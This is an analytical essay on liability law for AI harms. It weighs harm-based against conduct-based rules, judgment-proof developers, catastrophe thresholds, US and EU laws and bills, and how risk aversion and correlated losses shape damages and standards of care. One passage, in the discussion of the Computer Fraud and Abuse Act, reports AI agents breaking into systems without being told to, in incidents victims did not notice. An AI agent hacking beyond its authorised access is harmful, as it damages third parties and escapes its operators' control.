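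A harm-based rule makes someone pay only after harm occurs, while a conduct-based rule penalises a dangerous act or omission whether or not harm follows. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of a hotel that opens without sprinklers, which the state would fine under a conduct-based rule even if the hotel never had a fire, but which would pay under a harm-based rule only if a fire injured someone. The state can also prevent an act altogether, for instance by refusing to let a nuclear plant operate. Blocking the release of an AI model would be prevention of this kind.

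### When the two rules deter equally

Suppose releasing a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm. The state could charge the developer $100 million at release, or a court could make it pay $10 billion if the harm occurs. A risk-neutral developer that can pay the full $10 billion expects to lose $100 million either way. Under both rules, it would release the model if the release were worth $150 million to it, but not if it were worth $60 million.

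In *The Scope of Punishment*, Garoupa and Obidzinski (2006) reach the same result in a simple model of public enforcement. They add that conduct-based sanctions are lower but fall on more people. If 100 firms each made this release, all 100 would pay the $100 million charge, while on average only one would pay the $10 billion bill.

The two rules give a developer the same incentive to be careful only if the charge for dangerous conduct depends on the actual risk. Suppose a $30 million safeguard would halve the chance of harm, cutting expected damages from $100 million to $50 million. Under the harm-based rule, the developer buys the safeguard because it saves more than it spends. Under a flat charge of $100 million per release, the safeguard saves it nothing. To restore the incentive, the regulator would have to notice the safeguard, judge how well it works and lower the charge to $50 million.

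The table shows how easily liability for harm and liability for dangerous conduct can stop working equally well. In every row, the release is worth $60 million to the developer and the true expected harm is $100 million, so society would be better off without it.

| Situation | Expected bill under the harm-based rule | Expected charge under the conduct-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer can pay, and everyone knows the risk | $100 million, no release | $100 million, no release |
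| Developer has only $2 billion | $20 million, release | $100 million, no release |
| Developer thinks the risk is 0.1% | $10 million, release | $100 million, no release |
| Regulator thinks the risk is 0.1% | $100 million, no release | $10 million, release |
| Regulator catches one such release in five | $100 million, no release | $20 million, release |

### Assets and knowledge

Conduct-based rules work with much smaller payments than harm-based rules. In Shavell's example, an act is worth 50 to the person who commits it and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The threat of damages deters that person only if they have at least 500 to lose. A charge of 100 imposed whether or not harm occurs deters anyone who has at least 50.

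For the same expected harm, the rarer the harm is, the more assets a developer needs before a harm-based rule will deter it. With a 1% chance of harm, the developer in the table needs $6 billion in assets before the rule will stop the $60 million release. If the same expected harm came from a 0.1% chance of $100 billion, the developer would need $60 billion. Most of the expected loss from threshold harm often lies in one unlikely event, so limited assets are a stronger argument for conduct-based rules here than for car accidents.

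Either rule can be better, depending on who knows more about the danger. Shavell argues that if the state doesn't know how dangerous it is to leave a live wire exposed, it does better to wait for an injury and make the owner pay. If the state knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the farmer doesn't, the threat of damages will have little effect, so the state should ban the insecticide or tell the farmer. Garoupa and Obidzinski likewise conclude that when people disagree about the probability of harm, the choice of rule depends on whether the enforcer or the average individual is better informed.

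For AI, the relevant knowledge is often split between developers and regulators. A developer knows more than any regulator about how its model fails. But the point at which a payment system stops depends on how many banks use the same model and what backups they have. A financial regulator can ask all the banks, while the developer may have no way to find out. This favours harm-based rules for flaws inside the model and conduct-based rules, such as limits on how many critical firms may rely on one model, for thresholds in the systems that use it.

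Harm-based rules also leave the release decision to whichever developer is most confident that the model is safe. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins the auction. Suppose three developers could each make the release in the table, and they estimate its risk at 0.2%, 1% and 1.8%. Their estimates are right on average, but only the first developer expects liability below $60 million, so the developer that most underestimates the risk releases the model. A rule that required the same precautions from all three would not depend on their estimates.

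### What happens after release

A developer can often still prevent harm after releasing a model, but a charge paid at release gives it no reason to do so. In the payment-system example from the first section, each affected firm loses $1 million, and if a fault hits more than 1,000 firms, the system stops, at a cost of $50 billion. Suppose the fault has hit 900 firms and has an even chance of reaching 1,500. The developer can stop it now by shutting down its product, which would cost $200 million in lost sales.

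If the developer has already paid a release charge and owes nothing more, it saves $200 million by leaving the product running. If it is liable for all the harm and can pay, shutting down saves it $25.3 billion in expected damages. Even a developer with $20 billion would shut down, because it would otherwise have a 50% chance of losing the $19.1 billion it has left after paying for the first 900 firms. The judgment-proof problem is much less serious at this stage because the catastrophe is no longer unlikely.

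But a developer with only $500 million is already bankrupt once 900 firms have been hit, so liability gives it no further reason to act. A fine for failing to shut down wouldn't help either. The government would need the power to order a shutdown, or to prosecute the managers who refused.

Harm-based rules are usually cheaper to enforce, because most dangerous behaviour harms nobody. Shavell guesses that penalising all of it would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law handles now. This is a strong argument against conduct-based rules for the many thousands of businesses that deploy AI agents, but a weak one for frontier developers, since there are only a handful of them and inspectors could examine every major release.

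A fine moves money from one party to another, while imprisonment uses up resources, which is a further reason to prefer a rule that sends fewer people to prison. A risk-averse firm would rather pay a certain $100 million than face a 1% chance of owing $10 billion, so the harm-based rule deters it more strongly and may discourage it from making worthwhile releases.

### Rules in between

Most real rules combine conduct and harm.

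| Rule | What triggers payment | What determines the amount |
|---|---|---|
| Charge at release | The release | The expected harm |
| Regulatory fine | Breaking a safety rule | The statute |
| Near-miss damages | A harm the developer can pay for | That harm, plus the catastrophe risked |
| Negligence | Harm caused by careless conduct | The harm |
| Strict liability | Harm | The harm |

Under negligence, a developer pays only if someone has been hurt and a court finds that the developer was careless. Dangerous conduct is easier to identify after something has gone wrong, so waiting for harm has an advantage. But when harm can jump past a threshold, negligence shares weaknesses with both purely harm-based and purely conduct-based liability. The court must know how much care was right, as a regulator must, and the developer owes damages only after the catastrophe, when it may be unable to pay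 them.

Near-miss damages are also owed only after harm occurs, but usually a smaller and more likely harm. For a developer to bear the whole risk, the payment must equal the expected harm divided by the probability that the payment is triggered. If the expected harm is $100 million, the developer must pay $100 million if charged at release, $1 billion if charged after a near miss that had a 10% chance of happening, or $10 billion if charged after a catastrophe that had a 1% chance. Charging the developer earlier requires a smaller payment, but someone has to judge the danger with less evidence.

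### Should regulation or tort law come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues call tort law "subsidiary" in governing frontier AI. They would use it to fill the gap until governments regulate AI properly, and to support regulation afterwards. Weil would instead rely mainly on tort law and use regulation to cover what it misses.

Weil starts from the fact that developers create risks for other people without paying for them. Economists often recommend a tax in such cases. A tax suits climate change because governments can measure a factory's emissions but can't trace a particular flood to them. He thinks AI is the reverse, because nobody can measure the risk of a release accurately enough to tax it, but people will often be able to trace the harm to a particular system. This is a good argument for harm-based rules in general, but it is less convincing for threshold harm, where the traceable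 damage may come too late to matter.

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can write useful safety rules yet. Weil says no set of rules could make arbitrarily capable AI safe, short of a global ban on systems above some level of capability. A regulator can make companies adopt established precautions but cannot easily make them look for new ones, whereas strict liability can. He adds that liable developers would probably follow the clearly worthwhile rules anyway.

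That last point holds only for developers that can pay. For the others, Shavell's account of fire safety suggests a sensible way to divide the work between regulation and liability. Regulators require sprinklers because they are clearly worth having and easy to check. They don't write rules about oily rags in storage closets, which liability can deal with. Some AI precautions are like sprinklers, such as staged releases, records of what agents do, and test environments that are actually cut off from the internet. Many more are like keeping oily rags out of closets, including how an engineer handles an odd test result at the end of the day.

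Speed is a problem for both liability and regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that tort cases can take years or even decades to reach judgment and that most viable claims settle before then, so courts set new precedents slowly. Weil replies that legislatures should set the liability rules in advance, since developers respond to the liability they expect. This is a fair answer, but it means his plan needs new statutes, just as regulation does.

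Regulation also has weaknesses, as van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge. Regulators may fall behind the technology or come under the influence of the companies they oversee. A company would find it harder to influence courts in 50 states than one federal agency. Tort law also gives companies a reason to obey regulations, because courts treat a breach of a safety statute as strong, and sometimes conclusive, evidence of negligence.

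Weil concedes several gaps besides the lack of warning shots. Tort law can't easily reach developers in other countries or a project the government has taken over, and it misses some indirect harm. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds to the competition by rushing out an unsafe system. No court would hold Meta liable for the result, so Weil accepts that governments may need to regulate the publication of models directly.

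Weil's answer to overconfident developers is also partly a conduct-based rule. He would forbid developers to deploy a dangerous system unless they had liability insurance or enough capital of their own. Deploying without either would be illegal even if nobody was hurt. Weil calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation.

Van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger argument about the jump in harm past a threshold, at least where the jump exceeds what a developer can pay and no near miss is likely. For harm that a developer can pay for, Weil is more persuasive, because liability gives developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of.

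### Laws that regulate conduct

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires published safety frameworks, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), from the payments news site The Paypers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

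Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits matter because a conduct-based rule works only if someone can observe the developer's conduct.

These laws don't charge developers for the risk they create. A developer whose model carries a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm pays nothing if it publishes a plan, follows it and reports on time. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its published plan, but if the developer skipped a $30 million safeguard it had promised, a single $1 million fine would still leave it $29 million better off. The penalty also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the plan vague. The laws may have a larger effect through tort law, since a broken promise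 would help a plaintiff prove negligence.

The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*, August 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum is €900 million, more than the expected harm in the example.

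### Europe's law on harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive bases liability on harm. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

The old directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least €70 million. The new one removes that option. Suppose a defect in a medical AI system injured 10,000 people at €100,000 each. A €70 million cap would have left each of them with €7,000, while the new rules let them recover the full €1 billion if the producer can pay it.

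The directive offers little compensation when a payment system stops. It covers death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not pure economic loss or damage to property used only for professional purposes, so most of the $50 billion jump would fall outside it.

### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks both support that approach, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. On 9 October the administration's AI task force also made a conduct-based demand, telling companies to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences.

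Existing law does not fully cover hacking by AI agents. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is partly conduct-based because it can punish an intrusion that does little damage. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, points out that nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic told the agents to break into anything. One lawyer replied that a company can claim ignorance only the first time this happens.

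The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would amend that statute. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could also prosecute attempts.

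This is close to negligence, except that prosecutors can also bring cases. That matters because victims who don't notice a break-in, as in the Anthropic incidents, won't sue. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes.

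Representative Trahan has put forward drafts of both kinds. Her Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a discussion draft from October, is harm-based and would make it easier for injured third parties to sue developers. The Great American AI Act, which she and Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in June, is conduct-based. Its measures include incident reports, outside audits, civil penalties and published plans for catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The June draft would override state laws on developing AI models but, as Hujber notes, leave common-law remedies in place, so victims could still sue in tort.

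A July bill from Representative Ted Lieu has penalties on a different scale, up to $20 million a day according to his office. Five days of violations could therefore cost as much as the $100 million of expected harm in the example.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would create a duty of care. This duty would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws and that the negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

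A "duty of care" can be either type of rule. It is conduct-based if officials enforce it before anyone is hurt, and ordinary negligence if victims have to sue over a breach. Whether a federal duty would also displace state tort law matters just as much, because that could leave victims with less legal recourse than they have now.

Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, from 2025, takes the second route. It would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable when their failure to take reasonable care causes harm, as Reason's critical article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) explains. None of these federal proposals had become law by early December 2026, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in January will lapse.

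### What the numbers trigger

Several laws and bills define a catastrophe by a number of casualties or a sum of money. The same threshold can have very different effects.

| Law or proposal | Line | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | A duty to plan for the risk, and a report if it happens |
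| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in 2025 | 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | A ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of such harm |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 people facing death or serious injury, or $1 billion in damage | A government power to act |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 computing operations in training | Duties to assess and reduce risks, and to report serious incidents |

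Crossing a threshold in this table doesn't make a developer liable to victims. New York later amended its law to bring it closer to California's model of plans and reports. The EU's threshold is based on the model rather than the damage, so it applies before anything has gone wrong.

California's threshold depends on the size of a possible disaster and hardly at all on its probability. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing $1.2 billion in damage and another has a 50% chance of causing $900 million. The expected harm is $12 million for the first and $450 million for the second, but only the first could cross the threshold. Counting each incident separately creates a similar problem, since five accidents that each kill 40 people stay below the threshold. However, a developer has little to gain by aiming just below it, because doing so avoids only some planning and paperwork.

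A threshold matters more when it limits a government power. *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would confine government action to imminent, catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) gives the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The casualty figure limits when officials could step in, but critics treat it as an excuse for smaller harms when they say the draft lets technology companies set an acceptable body count.

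The word "imminent" could cause more trouble than the $1 billion figure. In the payment-system example, direct losses reach $1 billion at 1,000 firms, when the system is about to stop, so officials who had to wait for that much actual damage would be too late. If the law let them act on a risk of $1 billion, they could step in at 500 firms, but they would have to show that the threshold existed and was close. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how narrow such a power is.

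### Protection above the line

The most worrying use of a harm threshold is to remove liability above it. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 people killed or seriously injured or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In July, Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315.

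Under a shield like this, a developer's liability can drop to zero as the damage grows. It might owe $900 million for $900 million of damage and nothing for $1.1 billion. Suppose a developer is choosing between two designs, one with a 10% chance of causing $800 million in damage and the other with a 10% chance of causing $5 billion. If it would be liable below the threshold, it expects to pay $80 million for the first design and nothing for the second, although the second does more than six times the harm.

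The incentive is worse once a failure has begun. A developer facing $900 million in damages would save money if the total rose above $1 billion. Deliberately allowing this would presumably count as reckless and forfeit the protection, but it is hard to tell whether a slow response was deliberate. In court, the developer would argue that the harm was greater than the victims claimed, in order to qualify for the protection.

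Supporters could reply that a shield gives up little deterrence because no developer can pay for a true catastrophe. This is reasonable for a $1 trillion loss but weak for a $1 billion loss, which a developer with $20 billion could easily pay. The shield would remove liability for losses between $1 billion and $20 billion, where liability still deters.

A more moderate idea is to make protection from liability depend on following safety rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues say this might balance innovation and safety, but they warn that it would weaken the incentive to do more than the rules require and could freeze safety practices at an early stage. Shavell also opposes treating compliance as a general defence because it would weaken that incentive, and regulators never know about every hazard, such as oily rags. A legislature that wants a numerical threshold in its statute can more safely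 use it to trigger a report or an inspection, where a misplaced threshold does little harm, than to decide who pays.

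## How does aversion to risk change the best rule?

Aversion to risk is a good reason to demand more care against catastrophes, because people would pay more than their average loss to avoid one. It also gives negligence an advantage over strict liability when one failure would hurt many people, since thousands of victims may be able to bear a loss that would ruin a single company. That advantage is probably not decisive for AI, because a large developer can bear far more than a household can, and the strangers it puts at risk have no say in how widely it deploys its systems.

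### What certainty is worth

Most of the examples so far assume that people care only about their average loss, but few people think about their own money this way. Franzoni (2026), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, gives the example of someone who earns $70,000 and has a 1% chance of losing $50,000. A precaution that removed the danger would save this person $500 on average, but they would pay up to $583 for it, and the extra $83 is called the risk premium.

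The premium exists because an extra dollar matters more to people who have less money. In the example, satisfaction with an income of w is proportional to w^0.7, so doubling someone's income raises their satisfaction by only 62%. The most the person would pay, c, makes a certain income of 70,000 − c exactly as good as the gamble:

(70,000 − c)^0.7 = 0.99 × 70,000^0.7 + 0.01 × 20,000^0.7.

Solving this gives c = 583.

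The person in the example is mildly averse to risk. Economists often measure this aversion with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is zero for someone who cares only about averages and 0.3 for this person. Franzoni reports estimates from about 0.2 to 4.5, and a conventional value of 1.4 that US regulators use. The same calculation gives very different results across that range.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Value of removing a 1% chance of losing $50,000 |
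|---|---|
| 0 | $500 |
| 0.3 | $583 |
| 1.4 | $1,126 |
| 4.5 | about $10,700 |

Insurance narrows the range a great deal. Suppose an insurer adds 30% to the average claim to cover its own costs (the loading). Full cover would cost $650, more than the person in the example would pay. They insure only $8,969 of the loss and bear the first $41,031 themselves. The precaution is then worth $577 to them, the sum of the $500 average loss, $27 of insurer's costs and $50 for the risk they still bear.

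Someone who can buy full insurance for $650 should pay no more than that for the precaution, however much they dislike risk. Without insurance, that limit doesn't apply, and a court would have to decide whether the right figure was $583 or $10,700.

### More care, slightly lower damages

Because victims bear the harm that remains under negligence, Franzoni adds their risk premium to the cost that society should minimise:

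x + p × h(x) + R(h(x)).

Here x is spending on care, p is the chance of an accident, h(x) is the loss if one happens, and R is the victim's risk premium for a loss of that size. The standard theory leaves out R. A court that compared a $550 precaution with only the $500 average loss would excuse an injurer for skipping it, but would require the precaution if it also counted the risk premium.

If victims can buy insurance, courts don't need to know how wealthy or risk-averse the victims are. If a loss has a 1% chance of happening, a precaution that reduced it from $50,000 to $49,000 would save $10 on average. But an insured victim could then buy $1,000 less cover, which would save $13 in premiums. The 30% difference is the loading, which is what insurers charge above the expected cost of claims. Franzoni advises courts to increase the expected benefit of a precaution by the loading, which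 is usually 30% to 40%.

These results apply to precautions that reduce the harm an accident does, such as releasing software in stages. Franzoni warns that when people are averse to risk, the results can differ for precautions that make accidents rarer, such as extra testing.

Under strict liability, the adjustment goes the other way. *On Liability and Insurance* (Shavell 1982) showed that damages should be somewhat lower than the harm if the injurer is risk-averse and uninsured. This is because a risk premium grows roughly with the square of the loss, so the premium for bearing a small part of a loss is very small. Suppose bearing the whole loss would carry a risk premium of $100 for either party. If the injurer pays 90% and the victim bears 10%, their premiums are $81 and $1, or $82 in total. The slightly lower damages do little harm to safety, because a risk-averse injurer already fears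 damages more than their average size would justify.

Damages should be higher if the victim is poorer or more averse to risk, but in Franzoni's model they should never exceed the harm. A fully compensated victim bears no risk. Higher damages would expose the victim to risk again, because an accident would leave them better off than no accident, and would also increase the injurer's risk.

If both parties can insure, full compensation is best unless victims can insure more cheaply than injurers. Franzoni thinks victims often can, because liability insurers also have to pay for lawyers and for inspecting their customers' precautions. Shavell says in his 2005 survey that if both sides can buy insurance at a price equal to the average claim, their aversion to risk hardly matters to the choice between strict liability and negligence.

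### Many people hurt at once

Insurance is much more expensive when everyone claims at the same time. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, imagines an insurer that sells $1 billion of theft cover to 40,000 car owners, each with an independent 1% chance of losing $25,000. Reserves of $12 million are almost certain to be enough. The same amount of cover against a single event that would trigger every policy, such as a change in the law, requires reserves of the full $1 billion. If holding reserves costs 4% a year, premiums for the single event have to be five times the average claims, while premiums for theft have to be only about 5% above average claims.

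Correlation also affects the choice of liability rule. *Correlated Accidents* (Franzoni, 2016) compares two defective products. General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could shut off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags. The company acknowledged 124 deaths, and the discovery of the defect was bad news for every owner of these cars. When a man found a decomposed mouse in his soft drink, other customers had no particular reason to worry about theirs. A flaw in a widely used AI model is more like the ignition switch defect.

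Franzoni's formula for the uncertainty in the total harm is

variance of total harm = n × Var × [1 + (n − 1)r],

where n is the number of people at risk, Var is the variance of each person's loss, and r is the average correlation between two people's losses. If r is 0, the losses are uncorrelated. If r is 1, either everybody is hurt or nobody is.

Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1% chance of losing $50,000. The average total loss is $5 million whatever the correlation. With a small correlation of 0.01, if one person is hurt, another person's chance of being hurt rises from 1% to about 2%. This still multiplies the variance of the total loss by 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, compared with independent losses. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically falls from its average, becomes about ten times as large.

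| Correlation r | Variance multiplied by | Standard deviation of the total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $0.5 million |
| 0.01 | 101 | $5.0 million |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | $15.7 million |
| 1 | 10,000 | $49.7 million |

In every row, an individual victim has the same 1% chance of losing $50,000. Correlation therefore adds to the risk under strict liability, where the developer bears the total loss, but not under negligence, where each victim bears only their own.

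To compare the rules, Franzoni first supposes that a court requires exactly the care that a strictly liable developer would choose. Accidents are then equally likely under both rules, and the only difference is who bears the risk. In the model, the risk premium is half the variance multiplied by the bearer's aversion to risk. If that aversion is a for the developer and b for the average victim, negligence is better when

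a × [1 + (n − 1)r] > b.

If the court can improve on this standard of care, negligence has an even larger advantage. With 10,000 people and a correlation of 0.01, negligence is better unless victims are more than 101 times as risk-averse as the developer. For any fixed positive correlation, if the developer is at all risk-averse, negligence is better once there are enough victims.

Strict liability does better when the total harm is predictable but nobody knows who the victims will be. If a system is certain to injure 100 of its 10,000 users, each user faces a 1% chance of injury, but the developer knows its bill in advance, so strict liability removes the uncertainty completely. Now suppose there is instead a 1% chance that a flaw injures all 10,000. Each user's risk and the average total harm are the same, but strict liability would leave the developer with either no bill or an enormous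 one. In the model, strict liability is therefore better for a steady stream of ordinary AI errors, and negligence is better for a rare failure that hits everyone. Franzoni thinks this helps to explain why American courts treat manufacturing defects more strictly than design defects.

### Damages that shrink as victims multiply

In *The design of liability rules for highly risky activities* (2003), Nell and Richter find that when harms are perfectly correlated, the best damages for each victim fall towards zero as the number of victims grows without limit.

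A simplified version, which ignores the developer's incentives, shows why. If the developer and its victims are all equally averse to losing a given sum, the best arrangement is to divide the total loss equally among them. If nine victims each lose $50,000, ten parties share a total loss of $450,000. Each bears $45,000, so each victim receives $5,000 in damages. With 10,000 victims, each party bears about $49,995 and each victim receives about $5. Every additional victim adds to the total loss but also adds another person to bear it, while there is still only one developer.

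The developer would pay $50,000 in total for $500 million of harm, which would give it little reason to be careful. Something else, such as a required standard of care, would have to keep people safe. Franzoni reports that Nell and Richter show negligence comes close to the ideal in this extreme case if there is a limit to how much care an injurer can take. But this result does not carry over to an injurer that can buy insurance, even if the insurance is expensive.

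### A developer is richer than its victims

A developer with $20 billion can bear a $50,000 loss more easily than someone with $70,000 can, but dividing the loss equally ignores this difference. It makes more sense to assume that both are equally averse to losing a given fraction of their wealth. In that case, still ignoring incentives, the best arrangement is for everyone to lose the same fraction.

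The table applies this to a developer with $20 billion and victims who each have $70,000 and lose $50,000 at the same moment.

| Number of victims | Total loss | Fraction that everyone should lose | Share of the total loss that the developer should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $500 million | 2.4% | 97% |
| 400,000 | $20 billion | 42% | 42% |
| 20 million | $1 trillion | 70% | 1.4% |

With 10,000 victims, the developer should pay almost full compensation even though the harms are perfectly correlated. Correlation alone is therefore a weak reason to excuse a large company from paying for losses it can easily afford.

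If a $1 trillion loss falls on 20 million victims, the developer should pay only 1.4% of it, or about $14 billion. The developer has only $20 billion, so under strict liability it would go bankrupt after paying 2%. Victims would bear nearly all of the loss under either rule, so negligence can't do much more to spread it.

### What the models leave out

The comparison in Franzoni's main model fixes the number of people at risk, so it leaves out the excessive activity that negligence allows. In the earlier example of cumulative harm, strict liability was worth 2,500 more to society than negligence. For negligence to be the better rule, the developer's risk premium under strict liability would have to exceed the victims' premium under negligence by more than 2,500, which is twice the harm the developer would pay for.

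Nell and Richter acknowledge this difficulty. In their 2001 working paper, they conclude that negligence is better for highly risky activities if insurance markets are imperfect and the injurer deals with its victims through a market. They find no clear result when the victims have no market relationship with the injurer, as would be true of many people harmed when an AI developer's system stops a payment system.

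A negligence rule also depends on the court being able to work out how much care a strictly liable developer would take. If the court overlooked a jump in the harm and set the standard too low, spreading the remaining risk well would do little to make up for the inadequate care.

The 2016 model also relies on an approximation that works only for small losses. For a 1% chance of losing $50,000 out of $70,000, it gives a risk premium of $53 instead of the correct $83. With the US regulators' coefficient of 1.4, it gives $248 instead of $626. Franzoni shows that the main conclusions hold without the approximation, but its errors show why the size of each victim's loss matters, even when a harm is spread over many people. Negligence leaves victims to bear their own losses. This is tolerable if a million people each lose $50, but much less so if they each lose most of a year's income, and some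 victims of a catastrophe would die.

A failure that spreads can also hurt the same person in several ways. Someone whose bank stops working might lose both their wages and their small business's customers. Suppose a person earning $70,000 faces two possible losses of $25,000, each with a 1% chance. With Franzoni's mild degree of risk aversion, removing both risks is worth $531 if the losses never happen together and $583 if they always do, although the average loss is $500 in both cases. In a 2024 draft of the same article on costly insurance, Franzoni concludes that courts should require more care, and award higher damages under strict liability, when uninsured people are likely to suffer several harms at once.

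Correlation between different victims' harms has no such clear effect on the best level of damages. It makes the developer's risk harder to bear, which is a reason to lower damages. But it also makes a liable developer more careful, so the best level could be higher or lower.

### Whose aversion matters?

The argument for protecting a developer from risk depends on who would suffer if it had to pay. A shareholder with 1% of their savings in the company loses at most that 1% if it fails, so economists often presume that large public companies are indifferent to risk. Franzoni points out that these companies still spend money on managing risk, and gives several reasons: bankruptcy is costly, raising money after a disaster is expensive, and managers' pay depends on how well the company does. Smaller private firms are more clearly risk-averse if their owners have most of their money in the business.

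Managers' fears may make a company careful about losses it could survive, but they are much less useful against a catastrophe, because a chief executive loses the same job whether the company owes $25 billion or $1 trillion. The earlier developer has $20 billion and a 0.2% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. It would pay up to $40 million to remove the risk if it cared only about its average loss, and up to $57 million if it were as averse to risk as the person in Franzoni's example. Both amounts are far below the $2 billion of expected harm. A more fearful company would pay more, but it would pay the same to avoid a $100 billion catastrophe as a $1 trillion one.

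Shareholders with varied investments have less reason to want protection from liability than the developer's accounts would suggest, and more reason to want the developer to be careful. Suppose a pension fund owns shares in the developer and in the thousand firms that its faulty software has harmed. Any damages the developer pays mostly move money from one of the fund's investments to another. The fund loses from the catastrophe itself, and no liability rule can insure it against that loss.

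The public is the most obviously risk-averse party. Most people cannot spread their wages, homes or health across hundreds of investments, and they often can't buy insurance against a failure that would hit everyone at once.

### Three meanings of a risk-averse rule

A lawmaker who wants liability law to be "risk-averse" could choose any of three designs, which protect different people.

| Design | Whom it mainly protects | Main drawback |
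|---|---|---|
| A stricter standard of care for catastrophic risks | People who might be hurt | A developer that meets the standard owes victims nothing |
| Damages that include a risk premium | People who might be hurt later, because the developer has more reason to be careful | It overcharges the developer if victims receive full compensation anyway |
| Limits that protect the injurer from ruin | The developer's shareholders, lenders and managers | Victims bear the losses above the limit, and the developer has less reason to prevent them |

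The best-supported change is a stricter standard of care. Suppose the $1 trillion catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening and would take $50,000 from each of 20 million people who earn $70,000. If they have no insurance, removing the risk is worth about $2.3 billion to them with Franzoni's mild degree of risk aversion, and about $4.5 billion with the US regulators' coefficient. Under the higher estimate, a $3 billion safeguard could be well worth requiring, even though it costs more than the average loss of $2 billion.

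But Franzoni's result holds only if the injurer would rather meet the standard than pay damages. A developer that expects to lose only $40 million if it ignores the standard will not spend $3 billion to meet it, unless it is extremely afraid of bankruptcy. Franzoni notes that the same analysis applies to safety standards that a government enforces with fines or criminal penalties. For catastrophes too large for a developer to pay for, the stricter standard therefore belongs in regulation as well as in negligence law.

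Adding a risk premium to ordinary damages conflicts with Franzoni's finding that damages should never exceed the harm. But near-miss damages charge the developer for a catastrophe whose victims would mostly go uncompensated. Those people would bear the risk, so it makes sense to count their premium. In the clinical-trial example, a court that included the premium would start from an expected catastrophic cost of $2.3 billion or $4.5 billion instead of $2 billion. This would make the awards even harder to reconcile with the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages.

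Nell and Richter argue that capping liability, or exempting losses nobody could foresee, can make strict liability more efficient. Shavell's 2014 article makes a related argument about new laws. In his model, firms don't know whether the state will discover that their activity is dangerous and impose a new rule, and they can't insure against this. He concludes that the new standard of care should be lower than an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would suggest, and that new damages should be lower than the harm. Relaxing the ideal standard slightly costs society almost nothing but reduces the firms' risk.

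Shavell would lower the standard of care when risk is uninsured, while Franzoni would raise it. They disagree because Shavell models firms that don't know whether they will have to pay for precautions, and Franzoni models victims who don't know whether they will be hurt. The victims' uncertainty seems more important for catastrophic AI risks. If a developer has $20 billion in assets, a $3 billion safeguard would cost it 15% of them, while the catastrophe would cost each victim most of a year's income.

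Limits can also discourage the precautions that keep harm below a threshold. The payment-system fault described earlier has a 10% chance of occurring, and a staged release would stop it at 900 firms. For a developer with $20 billion that is liable for all the harm, the staged release would reduce expected damages by $955 million. With a $5 billion limit on liability, it would reduce them by only $205 million. If staging the release cost $500 million, the developer would do it only without the limit, even though the expected saving to society is $2.53 billion.

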